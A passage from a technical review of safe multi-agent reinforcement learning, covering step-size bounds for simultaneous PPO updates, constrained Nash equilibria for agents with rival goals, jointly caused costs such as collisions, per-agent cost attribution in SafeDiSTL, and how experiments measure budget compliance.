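The simplest way to train without a coordinator is to give each agent its own PPO learner, which treats the other agents as part of the environment even though they are changing too. Sun and colleagues' reward bound for simultaneous updates explains why this can still work for a shared reward, as long as the team's total policy change stays small. They therefore recommend a narrower clipping range for larger teams. If an agent's probability ratios all stay within 0.2 of 1, its action probabilities shift by at most 0.1. Five such agents could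 shift by 0.5 in total, so each would need a range of 0.04 to keep the team's total within 0.1.

Small changes are safe because the error from ignoring teammates shrinks with the product of the agents' changes. If each of the two robots at the crossing raises its probability of entering by 0.2, the sum of their estimates understates the increase in their probability of meeting by 4 percentage points. If each raises it by only 0.02, the error is 0.04 points.

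A general version of this argument (derived here) leads to a guarantee without turns. Let $\alpha_i$ be the largest shift in agent $i$'s action probabilities in any state, $\epsilon$ the largest absolute joint advantage, and $L_i$ the gain that agent $i$ predicts from its own change while its teammates keep their old policies. Then

$$J(\boldsymbol\pi')-J(\boldsymbol\pi)\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^nL_i-\frac{4\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\Big)^2\ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L_i-\frac{4n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha_i^2\Big].$$

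The first inequality combines the error from teammates' simultaneous changes with the error from using old states. The second uses the fact that the square of a sum of $n$ numbers is at most $n$ times the sum of their squares. Each agent can maximize its own bracket without knowing what the others do, and keeping its old policy makes the bracket zero, so the reward cannot fall. When agents don't take turns updating, the penalty on each agent's step has to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

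#### A counterpart for costs

Sun and colleagues' theorem does not cover costs, and the result of Jordan and colleagues concerns the policies that training eventually finds. But the same argument gives a guarantee for each update if all agents observe a common cost (also derived here). Let $L_{C,i}$ be the increase in cost that agent $i$ predicts from its own change, and $\epsilon_C$ the largest absolute joint cost advantage. Each agent receives an equal share of the slack and accepts only policies with

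$$L_{C,i}+\frac{4n\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha_i^2\ \le\ \frac{d-J_C(\boldsymbol\pi)}{n}.$$

Adding up these conditions shows that the new joint policy is within budget. If the starting joint policy is feasible, every agent is allowed to keep its old policy, so the reward guarantee still holds. The agents need to know how many agents there are, but they don't have to take turns updating, exchange messages during training or share a critic.

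The new condition still permits only small steps. With two agents, $\gamma=0.99$, a largest cost advantage of 1 and a slack of 1, an agent whose change leaves the predicted cost the same may shift its action probabilities by up to 0.0025, which equals the 2021 theory's cap on total policy change. At a slack of 0.01, the new condition permits steps ten times as long as the 2021 cap does at that slack, and even longer steps if they lower the predicted cost.

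The condition also works for individual budgets if each agent observes every teammate's cost and satisfies a separate inequality of this kind for each one. In the pallet example, robot 2 would have to learn from robot 1's costs how a pallet in the aisle affects them. It cannot learn this under independent PPO with private costs.

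## 2023 to 2025: Agents with different goals or different learning rules

Two other assumptions remained even without the central program. The 2021 proof requires a shared reward, and every theorem so far requires all learners to follow the same procedure. Both assumptions can fail in a warehouse used by two companies, because the robots may earn money for different owners, and even robots with a common goal may run different software.

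### Where the reward proof breaks

Suppose two robots belong to rival firms. At every step, each either drives normally or rushes. Rushing adds 1 to a robot's own reward but subtracts 2 from the other's, because it blocks the aisle.

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Reward of robot 1 | Reward of robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3 | 3 |
| Rushes | Normal | 4 | 1 |
| Normal | Rushes | 1 | 4 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 2 | 2 |

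Both robots start out driving normally and take turns updating. Robot 1 switches to rushing, which raises its reward from 3 to 4. Robot 2 then switches too, which raises its reward from 1 to 2. Each robot gains from its own update, but both end the round with a reward of 2 instead of 3.

Robot 1's switch raises robot 1's reward by 1 and robot 2's switch lowers it by 2, for a total change of −1. As in the earlier example with a private bonus, robot 2 maximizes a different reward, so nothing prevents its switch from lowering robot 1's reward.

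The part of the theorem that bounds costs does not assume a shared reward. Where Lemma 4.3 holds, robots with competing rewards therefore stay within their cost budgets as long as they all keep to the step-size limits.

This example is a potential game, like those that Jordan and colleagues study. Its potential is the number of robots that rush, which rises with each turn while both robots become worse off. Some other games have no potential. If one robot gains by meeting the other and the second gains by avoiding the first, they can keep switching between two docks forever, because each switch benefits the robot that makes it.

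### Equilibrium instead of improvement

With different goals, theorems usually aim for a joint policy that no agent wants to leave. A feasible joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi^*$ is a constrained Nash equilibrium if

$$J_i(\pi^i,\boldsymbol\pi^{*,-i})\le J_i(\boldsymbol\pi^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every policy $\pi^i$ that keeps the joint policy feasible while the others stay at $\boldsymbol\pi^{*,-i}$. Another name for it is generalized Nash equilibrium, and *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (2025) uses the two as synonyms. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each agent chooses from a fixed set of policies. Here the choice may depend on what the others do, because they may already have used up a shared limit.

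Suppose the rival robots rush with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and a shared limit allows one rushing robot per step on average, so $p+q\le1$. Their rewards are $3+p-2q$ and $3+q-2p$. Rushing more always raises a robot's own reward, so every pair with $p+q=1$ is an equilibrium. If robot 1 uses the whole limit, the rewards are 4 and 1, and if they split it equally, both get 2.5. Both would get 3 if neither ever rushed, which is feasible but not an equilibrium. If they start from there and update in turn, the robot that updates first uses the whole limit.

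Equilibria are also hard to find. Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022), in *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, note that computing a constrained Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time. McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, reports that if a budget must hold at every moment instead of on average, even finding a feasible joint policy is NP-hard for two players with opposite goals.

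Chen, Ma and Zhou therefore turned to correlated equilibria, in which the agents can coordinate their random choices. They proved that a suitable version can be found in polynomial time and has no duality gap. This fits the earlier finding that a shared coin removes the gap for teams. *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) describes an older method in which a referee draws a joint action and tells each agent its part. Following the referee is each agent's best response only if the others follow too.

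### Two players with opposite goals

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no update can raise both rewards. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies two such players over $T$ episodes of $L$ steps. Each player moves through its own states and cannot affect the other's. Only the reward and a limit $b$ on the sum of their expected costs connect them.

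The players don't know how their states evolve and must learn this by playing. The rewards may change arbitrarily from episode to episode, but the costs must keep the same averages. If the costs could also change arbitrarily, no algorithm could keep both of the following totals small, even against an opponent with a fixed policy.

Let $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$ be the players' policies in episode $t$, and $J_t(\pi,\mu)$ the amount that the first player pays the second. With a constrained Nash equilibrium $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ for the $T$ episodes as a whole, the two totals are

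$$\text{Regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J_t(\pi_t,\mu^*)-J_t(\pi^*,\mu_t)\big],$$

$$\text{Violation}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[C_t(\pi_t)+C_t(\mu_t)-b\big]\Big),$$

where $C_t$ is a player's expected cost. Regret adds up how much worse each player does against an equilibrium opponent than the equilibrium policy would have done. Ding and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, both totals grow no faster than

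$$(|X|+|Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T\,(|A|+|B|)},$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the players' numbers of states and $|A|$ and $|B|$ their numbers of actions. With ten states and two actions each, and ten steps per episode, this is $400\sqrt T$. The average excess per episode is then at most 4 after 10,000 episodes and 2 after 40,000, if the constant is 1.

The violation is summed over episodes, so an episode that stays 5 units below the limit cancels one that exceeds it by 5. The theorem bounds this sum during learning, but any single episode may still be unsafe.

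Low regret also does not determine how the players divide the limit (derived here). Suppose a rushing robot takes 1 from its rival, and the limit again requires $p+q\le1$. Every split with $p+q=1$ is an equilibrium, and robot 1's result ranges from winning 1 per step to losing 1, whereas all equilibria of an ordinary zero-sum game have the same value. The regret per step is $1-(p+q)$, the unused part of the limit, whichever equilibrium is used for comparison. Both totals are therefore zero whenever the robots use the full limit, even if one robot gets all of it.

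In the method of Ding and colleagues, a single program must keep estimates for both players, give each its next policy, and set one Lagrange multiplier for their combined cost. When that cost exceeds its limit, both players have to give up reward to reduce it, since either may have caused the excess. The players compete for reward but must cooperate on safety, and the theorem doesn't cover an opponent that refuses to cooperate.

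### A solution that keeps changing

*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* allows any mix of common and conflicting interests. Das and colleagues (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, give each agent its own reward and impose shared limits on long-run averages. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. For the current Lagrange multipliers, a solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the game without limits, where each agent's reward includes the priced constraints.
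2. The agents follow these policies for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch.
3. They compare the epoch's costs with the limits and adjust the multipliers.

Das and colleagues illustrate the problem with two hunters who can catch a stag only together and must spend part of their time resting. In a numerical version derived here, each hunter earns 1 per step while they hunt together, and they must rest together at least a quarter of the time. The multiplier acts as a bonus for resting. If the solver always picks the better equilibrium, they hunt while the bonus is below 1 and rest when it is above 1. With a small learning rate $\alpha$, an epoch of hunting raises the bonus by $0.25\alpha$ and an epoch of rest lowers it by $0.75\alpha$. Once the bonus reaches 1, the hunters therefore rest about one epoch in four.

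The hunting policy breaks the rule and the resting policy earns nothing, but the sequence as a whole satisfies the rule and earns 0.75 per step. Das and colleagues call such a sequence a nonstationary constrained Nash equilibrium. They prove that the procedure produces one and that the long-run costs are feasible with probability 1. In the two-dock example by Chen, Huang and Zhou, similar switching kept the multiplier method from ever finding a feasible policy, but here the solution is the switching sequence itself.

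The guarantee applies only to the average over an infinitely long run. An epoch of 1,000 steps may contain no rest, and the guarantee no longer holds if the procedure is stopped to deploy the latest policy. It also requires the agents to keep adjusting the multipliers, change epochs together and use the same solver. If the game without the limits has several equilibria, the agents must also settle on the same one.

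Das and colleagues do not address running time, which depends mostly on the solver. The solver may have to solve a PPAD-complete problem in every epoch, though potential games and two-player zero-sum games are easier.

A follow-up, *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games*, gives each agent its own limits, which may depend on what all the agents do. Each agent adjusts its own multipliers from local observations, and the sequence of policies again converges to a nonstationary feasible equilibrium. The agents still solve a common game in every round, so they cannot each choose their own learning rule.

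### Staying safe at every step of a shared task

A team with one reward also needs the generalized form of equilibrium if its agents share a limit. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) considers such a team and requires a safety condition $h(x)\ge0$ to hold in every state $x$ the team visits, whereas MACPO limits an average cost.

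Some states satisfy the condition but are already hopeless. A cart moving at full speed one meter from a wall has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop. The method therefore looks for a controlled invariant set, a region of states in which the team can stay safe forever. For a joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi_h$ it uses the safety value

$$V_h(x)=\inf_{t\ge0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\,h(x_t),$$

where the $x_t$ are the states that follow $x$ and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The value is at least zero if the team stays safe from $x$ onward, and negative if it will break the condition at some point.

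Each agent has a safety policy and a task policy. The agents first take turns improving the safety policies, which can only raise the safety values. They then take turns improving the task policies for reward. On its turn, an agent may choose an action only if that action, combined with its teammates' current actions, leads to a state from which the safety policies can keep the team safe. Outside the known safe region, the task policies copy the safety policies.

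Li and Azizan prove that an agent always has at least one permitted action, that the known safe region never shrinks, and that the task policies converge to a generalized Nash equilibrium. If the team starts inside the known region, every intermediate task policy, as well as the final one, keeps the team safe at every step. The guarantee assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every policy is evaluated exactly, and that all agents take their turns.

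Updating one agent at a time can leave the safe region too small (derived here). Suppose two robots are carrying a table toward a pillar. They hit the pillar if both go straight and drop the table if only one swerves, which is equally bad. When both safety policies go straight, neither robot can improve the outcome by changing only its own policy, so the method classifies the state as unsafe even though the robots would pass safely if both swerved.

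The version for neural networks, Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC), uses Lagrange multipliers to restrict agents to the permitted actions, and Li and Azizan acknowledge that it does not inherit the strict guarantee. On six simulated robot tasks, it earned far more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its final policies violated the safety conditions no more often than theirs. But early in training on one of the robots, MADAC had more violations than MACPO because it first learned to run too fast. Li and Azizan took the settings for MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian from the 2021 code, which was written for average budgets, and this may explain part of the difference.

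### A learner outside the scheme

A robot can share the team's reward without following the team's update procedure, for instance because it runs ordinary PPO and updates on its own schedule. If its policy never changes, the other agents can treat it as part of the environment, and the 2021 theory still applies to them. Once it starts learning, its policy updates don't follow the theory's step limits.

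The cost bound in Lemma 4.3 of Gu and colleagues adds $\nu^i$ times the movement of every agent's policy to agent $i$'s cost. If one outsider's policy moves by a maximum KL divergence of 0.01 per update and the other policies do not change, a single update can raise the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.57, and eight updates in the same direction can raise it to about 0.95. The table, calculated for this report, shows how much agent $i$'s cost may rise after one update if the largest cost advantage is 1.

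| | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Increase allowed by Lemma 4.3 | 396 | 3.6 |
| Increase allowed by the cap on shifts in action probabilities | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Largest possible total cost, at up to 1 per step | 100 | 10 |

With $\gamma=0.99$, the lemma excludes nothing, because the total cost cannot exceed 100. The outsider would have to move about 400 times less to fit within a slack of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the lemma excludes the worst outcomes, but the 3.6 it allows is more than a third of the highest possible cost.

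The second row uses the bound derived earlier for cases where the lemma fails, which is $2\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest joint-action advantage. Pinsker's inequality gives $\alpha\le\sqrt{0.01/2}\approx0.071$. This bound is more informative, but it still allows 14 units, more than half of a budget of 25, and the next update may add a similar amount.

Lemma 4.3 is even less useful here than one would expect from the number 396, because its proof covers only cases where the outsider's actions do not affect agent $i$'s later costs. In those cases, an outsider moving alone does not raise agent $i$'s cost.

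Suppose robot 2 in the pallet example is the outsider, and robot 1 again has a cost of 0.9 and a budget of 1. Within a KL divergence of 0.01, robot 2 can raise its probability of leaving a pallet from 0.1 to about 0.148. This would raise robot 1's cost to 1.33, and robot 1 could do nothing to lower it.

These calculations show that a guarantee is missing. They do not measure how often or how badly outsiders push real teams over budget.

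An equilibrium doesn't protect against an agent that ignores the limit either, because its definition only considers changes that respect the limit. Suppose the two rival robots have split their limit equally, so each rushes half the time and earns 2.5. If robot 2 ignores the limit and always rushes, it earns 3, and the average number of rushing robots rises from 1 to 1.5. Robot 1 can bring the average back to the limit only by never rushing, which reduces its reward to 1.

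The team could reserve slack for an outsider if it knew how far the outsider's policy might move. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the more informative bound, it would need to reserve 14 units for every update of the size above. It would also have to remeasure its costs after each update, since the outsider may keep moving in the same direction.

Another option is to plan for a range of environments. In *Robust Constrained Markov Games*, Chang, Xu and colleagues assume that an adversary can vary how the environment responds, and they alternate worst-case planning with multiplier updates. If the range included every way an outsider might behave, the plan would account for the outsider, although it might be very cautious. Their method finds an exact equilibrium only under an additional condition, and they tested it in a small grid world.

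### Unfamiliar partners

Replacing a partner after training can push the cost over budget even if no agent is still learning. If robot 1 trains with a partner that leaves a pallet 10% of the time, its cost is 0.9. With a new partner that leaves one 30% of the time, the cost is 2.7, although robot 1's policy is the same.

The 2021 experiments did not test for this risk. Gu and colleagues trained all the agents in a task together with one algorithm, and those agents controlled the limbs of one robot or a pair of arms. Li and Azizan also trained whole teams with one method at a time. A test would combine agents from separate training runs, or let one partner keep learning by its own rule, and then measure every other agent's cost against its budget.

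## 2024 to 2026: Costs that agents cause together, and limits on every run instead of the average

A team can exceed a budget even if every agent follows the scheme, because some costs arise only from what several agents do at once. Gu and colleagues model agent $i$'s cost at each step, $C^i(s,a^i)$, as depending only on the state and that agent's own action. A collision between two cars does not fit this form, because neither car's action alone is enough to cause it.

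### Two cars at a crossing

The proof of Lemma 4.3 uses the assumption in one line:

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\boldsymbol\pi_k},\,\mathbf a\sim\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^i(s,a^i)\big]=\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\boldsymbol\pi_k},\,a^i\sim\pi^i_{k+1}}\big[A_C^i(s,a^i)\big].$$

The left side averages over the new actions of all agents, while the right side averages only over those of agent $i$. They are equal because the other agents' actions do not appear inside the brackets. If the cost depends on the joint action, the brackets must contain $A_C^i(s,\mathbf a)$, and the average then also depends on the teammates' new policies.

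Suppose two cars reach a junction and each independently enters with probability 0.1, so both enter with probability 0.01. If both enter, each incurs a cost of 1, and each car's expected cost must not exceed 0.03. Now both consider raising their probability to 0.2. Each assumes that the other still enters with probability 0.1, so it expects a cost of $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, which is within the limit. If both make the change, the true expected cost is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$, which is over the limit. By its own estimate, each car could go up to 0.3, but if both did, they would enter together 9% of the time.

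The lemma's allowance for teammates' movement does not cover this error (derived here). The allowance has $\gamma$ as a factor because it accounts for differences in the states the agents visit later. If the crossing is a single decision with nothing after it, both $\gamma$ and the allowance are zero.

Taking turns would solve the problem if the second car based its cost estimate on the first car's new policy. Its estimated cost for entering with probability $q$ would then be $0.2q$, and it would stop at 0.15. MACPO makes this kind of correction for rewards but not for costs. IsCPO, which Okawa and colleagues published in 2023, is meant for costs that concern the whole team. According to *SafeDiSTL*, IsCPO's agents update in random order and pass information along, so later agents can account for how earlier updates affected the shared constraint.

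Gu and colleagues argue in their defense that harm to others comes later, and as a description of the problem, this works even for collisions (derived here). The model can record a collision in the next state and assign a cost to both cars for being in that state. The cost then depends on the state alone, and the designer only has to multiply the budget by $\gamma$ to account for the one-step delay.

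The proof still fails after this change because, as in the pallet example, the estimate leaves out the other car's new policy, whether the cost comes at once or a step later. The defense is enough to make the proof work only where teammates don't affect an agent's later costs, as with a limit on each car's own speed on an empty road.

### Dividing a shared cost

*DeCOM* (2023) handles joint costs by limiting expected costs averaged over the team, and it splits each agent's policy into two modules so that the agents can share information. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) lets agents warn each other by broadcasting where they intend to go and whether they will yield. A learned hazard predictor controls when they broadcast.

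A team cost does not identify which agent should change its behavior. Suppose three robots are pushing a package toward an obstacle. One could steer it past by pushing sideways while the other two keep pushing toward the goal. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that were making progress also learn to hold back, and the package may stop moving. *SafeDiSTL* (October 2026) therefore gives each agent its own share of the cost.

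It first scores the violation. The designer states a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the package always keeps its distance from the obstacles." Every state then has a margin, which is negative if the package is too close. The cost of an episode is its worst violation. To assign this cost to particular moments, the program charges only for new records:

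$$\Delta c_t=\max\big(0,\ v_t-\max(v_0,\dots,v_{t-1})\big),$$

where $v_t$ is the size of the violation after step $t$, or zero if there is none. If the package intrudes on the safety distance by 3, 5 and then 2 centimeters, the charges are 3, 2 and 0, which add up to the worst violation of 5.

The program next measures each agent's influence. It calculates how much the worst margin of the whole episode would change if agent $i$ had acted slightly differently at step $t$ and all other actions had stayed the same. The exact worst margin depends on a single moment and a single obstacle, so the program differentiates a smoothed version that takes every step and obstacle into account. With $z_{i,t}$ as the size of the resulting gradient, agent $i$ of $N$ is charged

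$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}.$$

If three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, a charge of 2 centimeters each becomes 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6 centimeters. The average is still 2, so the team's total does not change.

The policy update resembles MAPPO with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Each agent's advantage is the shared reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times its own cost advantage, which is computed from the costs assigned to that agent and a critic that predicts future ones. The critic's predictions also provide a learning signal for decisions made well before a violation. The multiplier adjusts to the total team cost. All agents share one policy network, so they are not updated one at a time.

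The shares reflect only the strength of an agent's influence. A robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle may be assigned as much of the cost as one that pushes it just as effectively toward the obstacle, and *SafeDiSTL* lists this as a limitation. Preserving the total cost doesn't ensure that the policy gradient is correct on average. The method also doesn't solve the problem at the crossing, because both cars would still learn from data in which the other entered 10% of the time. The multiplier would rise only after the cars met too often in the next batch.

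### Packages, convoys and traffic

*SafeDiSTL* compares the method with MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, and with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on three simulated tasks, with six training runs each. In the first, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the second, four robots pass through gaps in two barriers while staying close enough to form a connected communication network. In the third, six districts control how much traffic they release into a city center, which becomes congested above about 8,786 vehicles.

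| Measure (percent) | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivered without violation, 1 obstacle | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 35.6 |
| The same, 2 obstacles | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 16.2 |
| The same, 3 obstacles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Destination reached without losing connection | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 43.9 |
| Completed car trips, relative to MAPPO | 100 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 71.4 |
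| Time above the traffic limit, relative to MAPPO | 100 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

SafeDiSTL did best on the combined measures, but it was not always the safest. With one obstacle, it kept the package at a safe distance in 82% of episodes, against 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, it did so in only 17%, against 21%. In the navigation task, the two methods kept the network connected about equally often (55% and 57%), and SafeDiSTL scored higher on the combined measure because its robots reached the destination more often.

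These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dividing the cost, because the two older methods also counted a cost for violations at every step, instead of only for new records, and gave each agent its own network. A better test keeps the new method but gives every agent an equal share. With one obstacle, the best equal-share version delivered the package safely in 5.6% of episodes, compared with 35.6% for the full method. In the navigation task, the best one reached 12.0%, compared with 43.9%. But in the traffic task, an equal-share version completed more trips than the full method (78.6% of MAPPO's number, compared with 71.4%) and spent almost as little time above the limit. Perhaps the six districts influence the center so similarly that equal shares are about right.

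During training, but not afterwards, the method needs a simulator with differentiable dynamics, one that can calculate how a small change in any action would alter everything that follows. Hard impacts make this difficult because a tiny change can decide whether two objects touch, so the package simulator used smoothed contact forces. Where gradients are unavailable, *SafeDiSTL* suggests estimating the effects of changing an action by repeated simulation. For three robots with two-dimensional actions and episodes of 500 steps, this would take about 3,000 extra simulations per episode, though each could start at the step where the action changes.

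### What an average allows

SafeDiSTL limits the average of the worst violations, so a few bad episodes can still hide among many good ones. The same is true of every budget on expected cost. Here are two robots whose episodes last 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for each step spent too close to a person:

| | Cost in 39 of 40 episodes | Cost in the remaining episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 25 | 25 | 25 |
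| Robot B | 0 | 1,000 | 25 |

Both robots meet a budget of 25. Robot B is usually perfectly safe, but in one episode out of 40 it stays too close to someone throughout.

A lower budget helps only up to a point. If every violation has a cost of at least 1, a budget of 0.001 per episode ensures that at most one episode in a thousand contains a violation. But a learner can hardly tell whether it meets such a budget, since a batch of 16 episodes could already be too small to check the ant robots' budget of 0.2. A budget of zero would rule out violations, but it leaves no slack, and the procedure behind MACPO's theorem cannot change any policy once two agents have no slack.

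### Checking where an action leads

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan) requires $h(x)\ge0$ in every state instead of on average, and permits an action only if the team can stay safe forever afterwards.

The check requires detailed knowledge of the dynamics. For an action $u_i$ and the teammates' actions $u_{-i}$, the program has to evaluate

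$$V_h\big(f(x,u_i,u_{-i})\big)\ge0,$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $V_h$ is the safety value. It therefore needs to know $f$ for every state and joint action it considers, and to calculate $V_h$ exactly. Checking one agent at a time keeps the number of checks manageable. For six agents with five actions each, it takes 30 checks per state, while checking every joint action would take 15,625.

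The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, in which the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. If a wheel can slip, an action can lead to several states, and the team would have to check all of them. If the slip could be large enough, every action might fail the check.

MADAC, the version for neural networks, does not need $f$ because it learns to estimate the safety value of a joint action from experience. However, its Lagrange multipliers reintroduce a kind of average (derived here), because each one responds to the mean safety value over many sampled states and falls whenever that mean is positive. If nine states have a value of +0.1 and the tenth has −0.5, the mean is +0.04, and the penalty weakens even though one of the ten actions is unsafe.

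### Slowing down near the limit

A controller with no learned parts can instead handle safety, while the agents learn only where to go. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use MAPPO to train a high-level policy that chooses a nearby target for each agent every eight time steps. The low-level controller turns each target into a movement and removes any part of that movement that would cause a collision, so the learning problem has no cost budget or Lagrange multiplier.

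The controller works with a margin $\mu\ge0$ that measures how far the agent is from its limit. Guo and colleagues write the safety condition as $h(s)\le0$, with the opposite sign from Li and Azizan, and turn it into the equation

$$h(s)+\mu=0.$$

The states and margins that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The agent is safe as long as it stays on this surface and its margin is not negative. The controller also limits how fast the margin can shrink, based on the margin's current size.

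Suppose a robot is approaching a shelf, and its speed in meters per second can't exceed its margin, the distance to the shelf in meters. From 2 meters away, it may approach at up to 2 meters per second, and from half a meter away, at up to half a meter per second. The limit falls toward zero as the robot gets closer, so it never hits the shelf.

With several obstacles and moving neighbors, the controller calculates the control $u$ and the margin's rate of change $u_\mu$ together:

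$$\begin{bmatrix}u\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J^{\dagger}\psi-k\,J^{\dagger}\big(h(s)+\mu\big)+B\,u_{\text{ref}}.$$

Here $J$ describes how the controls affect $h+\mu$, and $J^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, which finds the smallest control with a desired effect. The first term cancels $\psi$, the change in $h$ that doesn't depend on the controls, for example because a neighbor is moving. The second pulls the agent back to the surface if rounding errors have moved it off, with a strength set by $k$. The last takes the movement that the target requires, $u_{\text{ref}}$, and keeps only the part that follows the surface.

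In the proof, Guo and colleagues track the squared distance $\tfrac12\|h+\mu\|^2$ of each agent from the surface. The controller's first term removes the outside influences, the second can only reduce the distance, and the last has no effect on it. An agent that starts on the surface therefore stays on it. Each pair of nearby agents shares a collision constraint, so if every agent satisfies its own constraints, the whole team is safe at every moment, including during training.

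#### What the controller has to know

The calculation needs a model of each agent's motion in which the control enters linearly, $\dot s_i=f_i(s_i)+G_i(s_i)u_i$. Each control may affect only its own agent, and a control that satisfies the safety equation must lie within the agent's physical limits. The number of constraints that an agent is about to reach must not exceed the number of directions it can control, which is two for a robot on a flat floor. Agents must also observe their neighbors' positions and velocities.

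This last assumption seems too weak for the constraint in the experiments (derived here). That constraint includes a braking distance, which grows with the speed at which two agents approach each other, so how fast that distance changes depends on both agents' accelerations. To cancel $\psi$ exactly, an agent must therefore know its neighbor's current acceleration, which positions and velocities don't reveal. As at the crossing, each agent's safe choice depends on what the other is choosing at the same time.

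#### Nearly every run

Guo and colleagues tested the method on six simulated navigation tasks, four in two dimensions and two with drones, each with three agents. The table shows three of them. The first number is the percentage of agents that stayed safe for the whole episode, and the second is the percentage that also reached their goals.

| Task | Simple steering toward the goal | With the safety controller | With learned targets as well |
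|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over several goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Vehicles that steer like bicycles | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Simplified drones | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

The controller provides most of the safety, while most of the success in the first and third tasks comes from learning. Without learned targets, agents often got stuck or took poor routes. The full method did better than MAPPO-Lagrangian on both safety and success in all six tasks. Without retraining, it also kept agents almost perfectly safe when Guo and colleagues raised the number of agents or obstacles to as many as 21.

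The safety rate is per agent, so the share of episodes with a violation can be higher. For the bicycle-like vehicles, 1.4% of agents were unsafe. With three agents per episode, between 1.4% and 4.3% of episodes contained a violation, depending on how often several agents failed in the same episode.

Guo and colleagues trace these failures to differences between the theory and the program. The theorem assumes continuous time, but the simulator runs in discrete steps, and an agent can drift slightly over its limit during a step. Each agent considers only its three nearest neighbors and obstacles, so a fourth can come close without triggering a response. In a crowd, an agent may face more constraints than it has directions to move in. Estimates of the neighbors' states also contain errors. Smaller time steps would reduce the drift, but not the other problems.

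The method also depends on agents moving separately, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is less suited to tasks with complex physical contact, such as carrying objects. In the package task from *SafeDiSTL*, each robot's push moves the package that the other two are pushing, so the theorem does not apply.

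## 2021 to 2026: How often the budgets were met in tests

Guo and colleagues counted the agents that stayed safe for a whole episode. Most tests of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian report average costs instead, and some report them only for the end of training. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Four measures of keeping a budget

Suppose a team has a budget of 25, and its expected cost after five successive updates is 20, 24, 31, 27 and 23. For the third update, the upper bound on cost from Lemma 4.3 was 60. Under the last policy, nine in ten episodes cost nothing and one costs 230, for an average of 23.

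| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Bound at an update: is the new cost below the bound? | Yes at the third update, since 31 is less than 60 |
| Average at every iteration: is each policy's expected cost within budget? | No, two of the five are over |
| Final average: is the last policy's expected cost within budget? | Yes |
| Episodes over budget: how many single episodes of the last policy cost more than 25? | 10% |

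Theorem 4.4 guarantees that every policy in the sequence is feasible, so only the bound and the average at every iteration test it. A final average within budget can follow a long series of violations, and the theorem doesn't limit the cost of single episodes. Even the average at every iteration mostly tests the implementations, because they leave out the theorem's step limits and its allowance for error.

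None of the studies discussed below reports how often the inequality in Lemma 4.3 held. Such a count would reveal little with the usual settings (derived here). If two agents each use the full KL limit of 0.0065 from the 2021 experiments, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, the bound allows a cost increase of 515. With a cost of up to 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the inequality would hold at every such update, including those that break the budget. A useful check would need much smaller steps or a game simple enough for exact calculation, such as the pallet example, where the inequality fails.

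### The 2021 experiments

Gu and colleagues built two sets of test tasks. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo adds obstacles and costs to Multi-Agent MuJoCo. An ant, or a chain of connected ants, walks along a corridor and has to stay upright and at least 1.8 meters from the walls. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, has to stay at least 9 meters from moving bombs. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, the agents control the joints of robot arms. Gu and colleagues describe lifting and stacking tasks but plot results only for one in which two arms insert a peg into a hole without touching marked areas.

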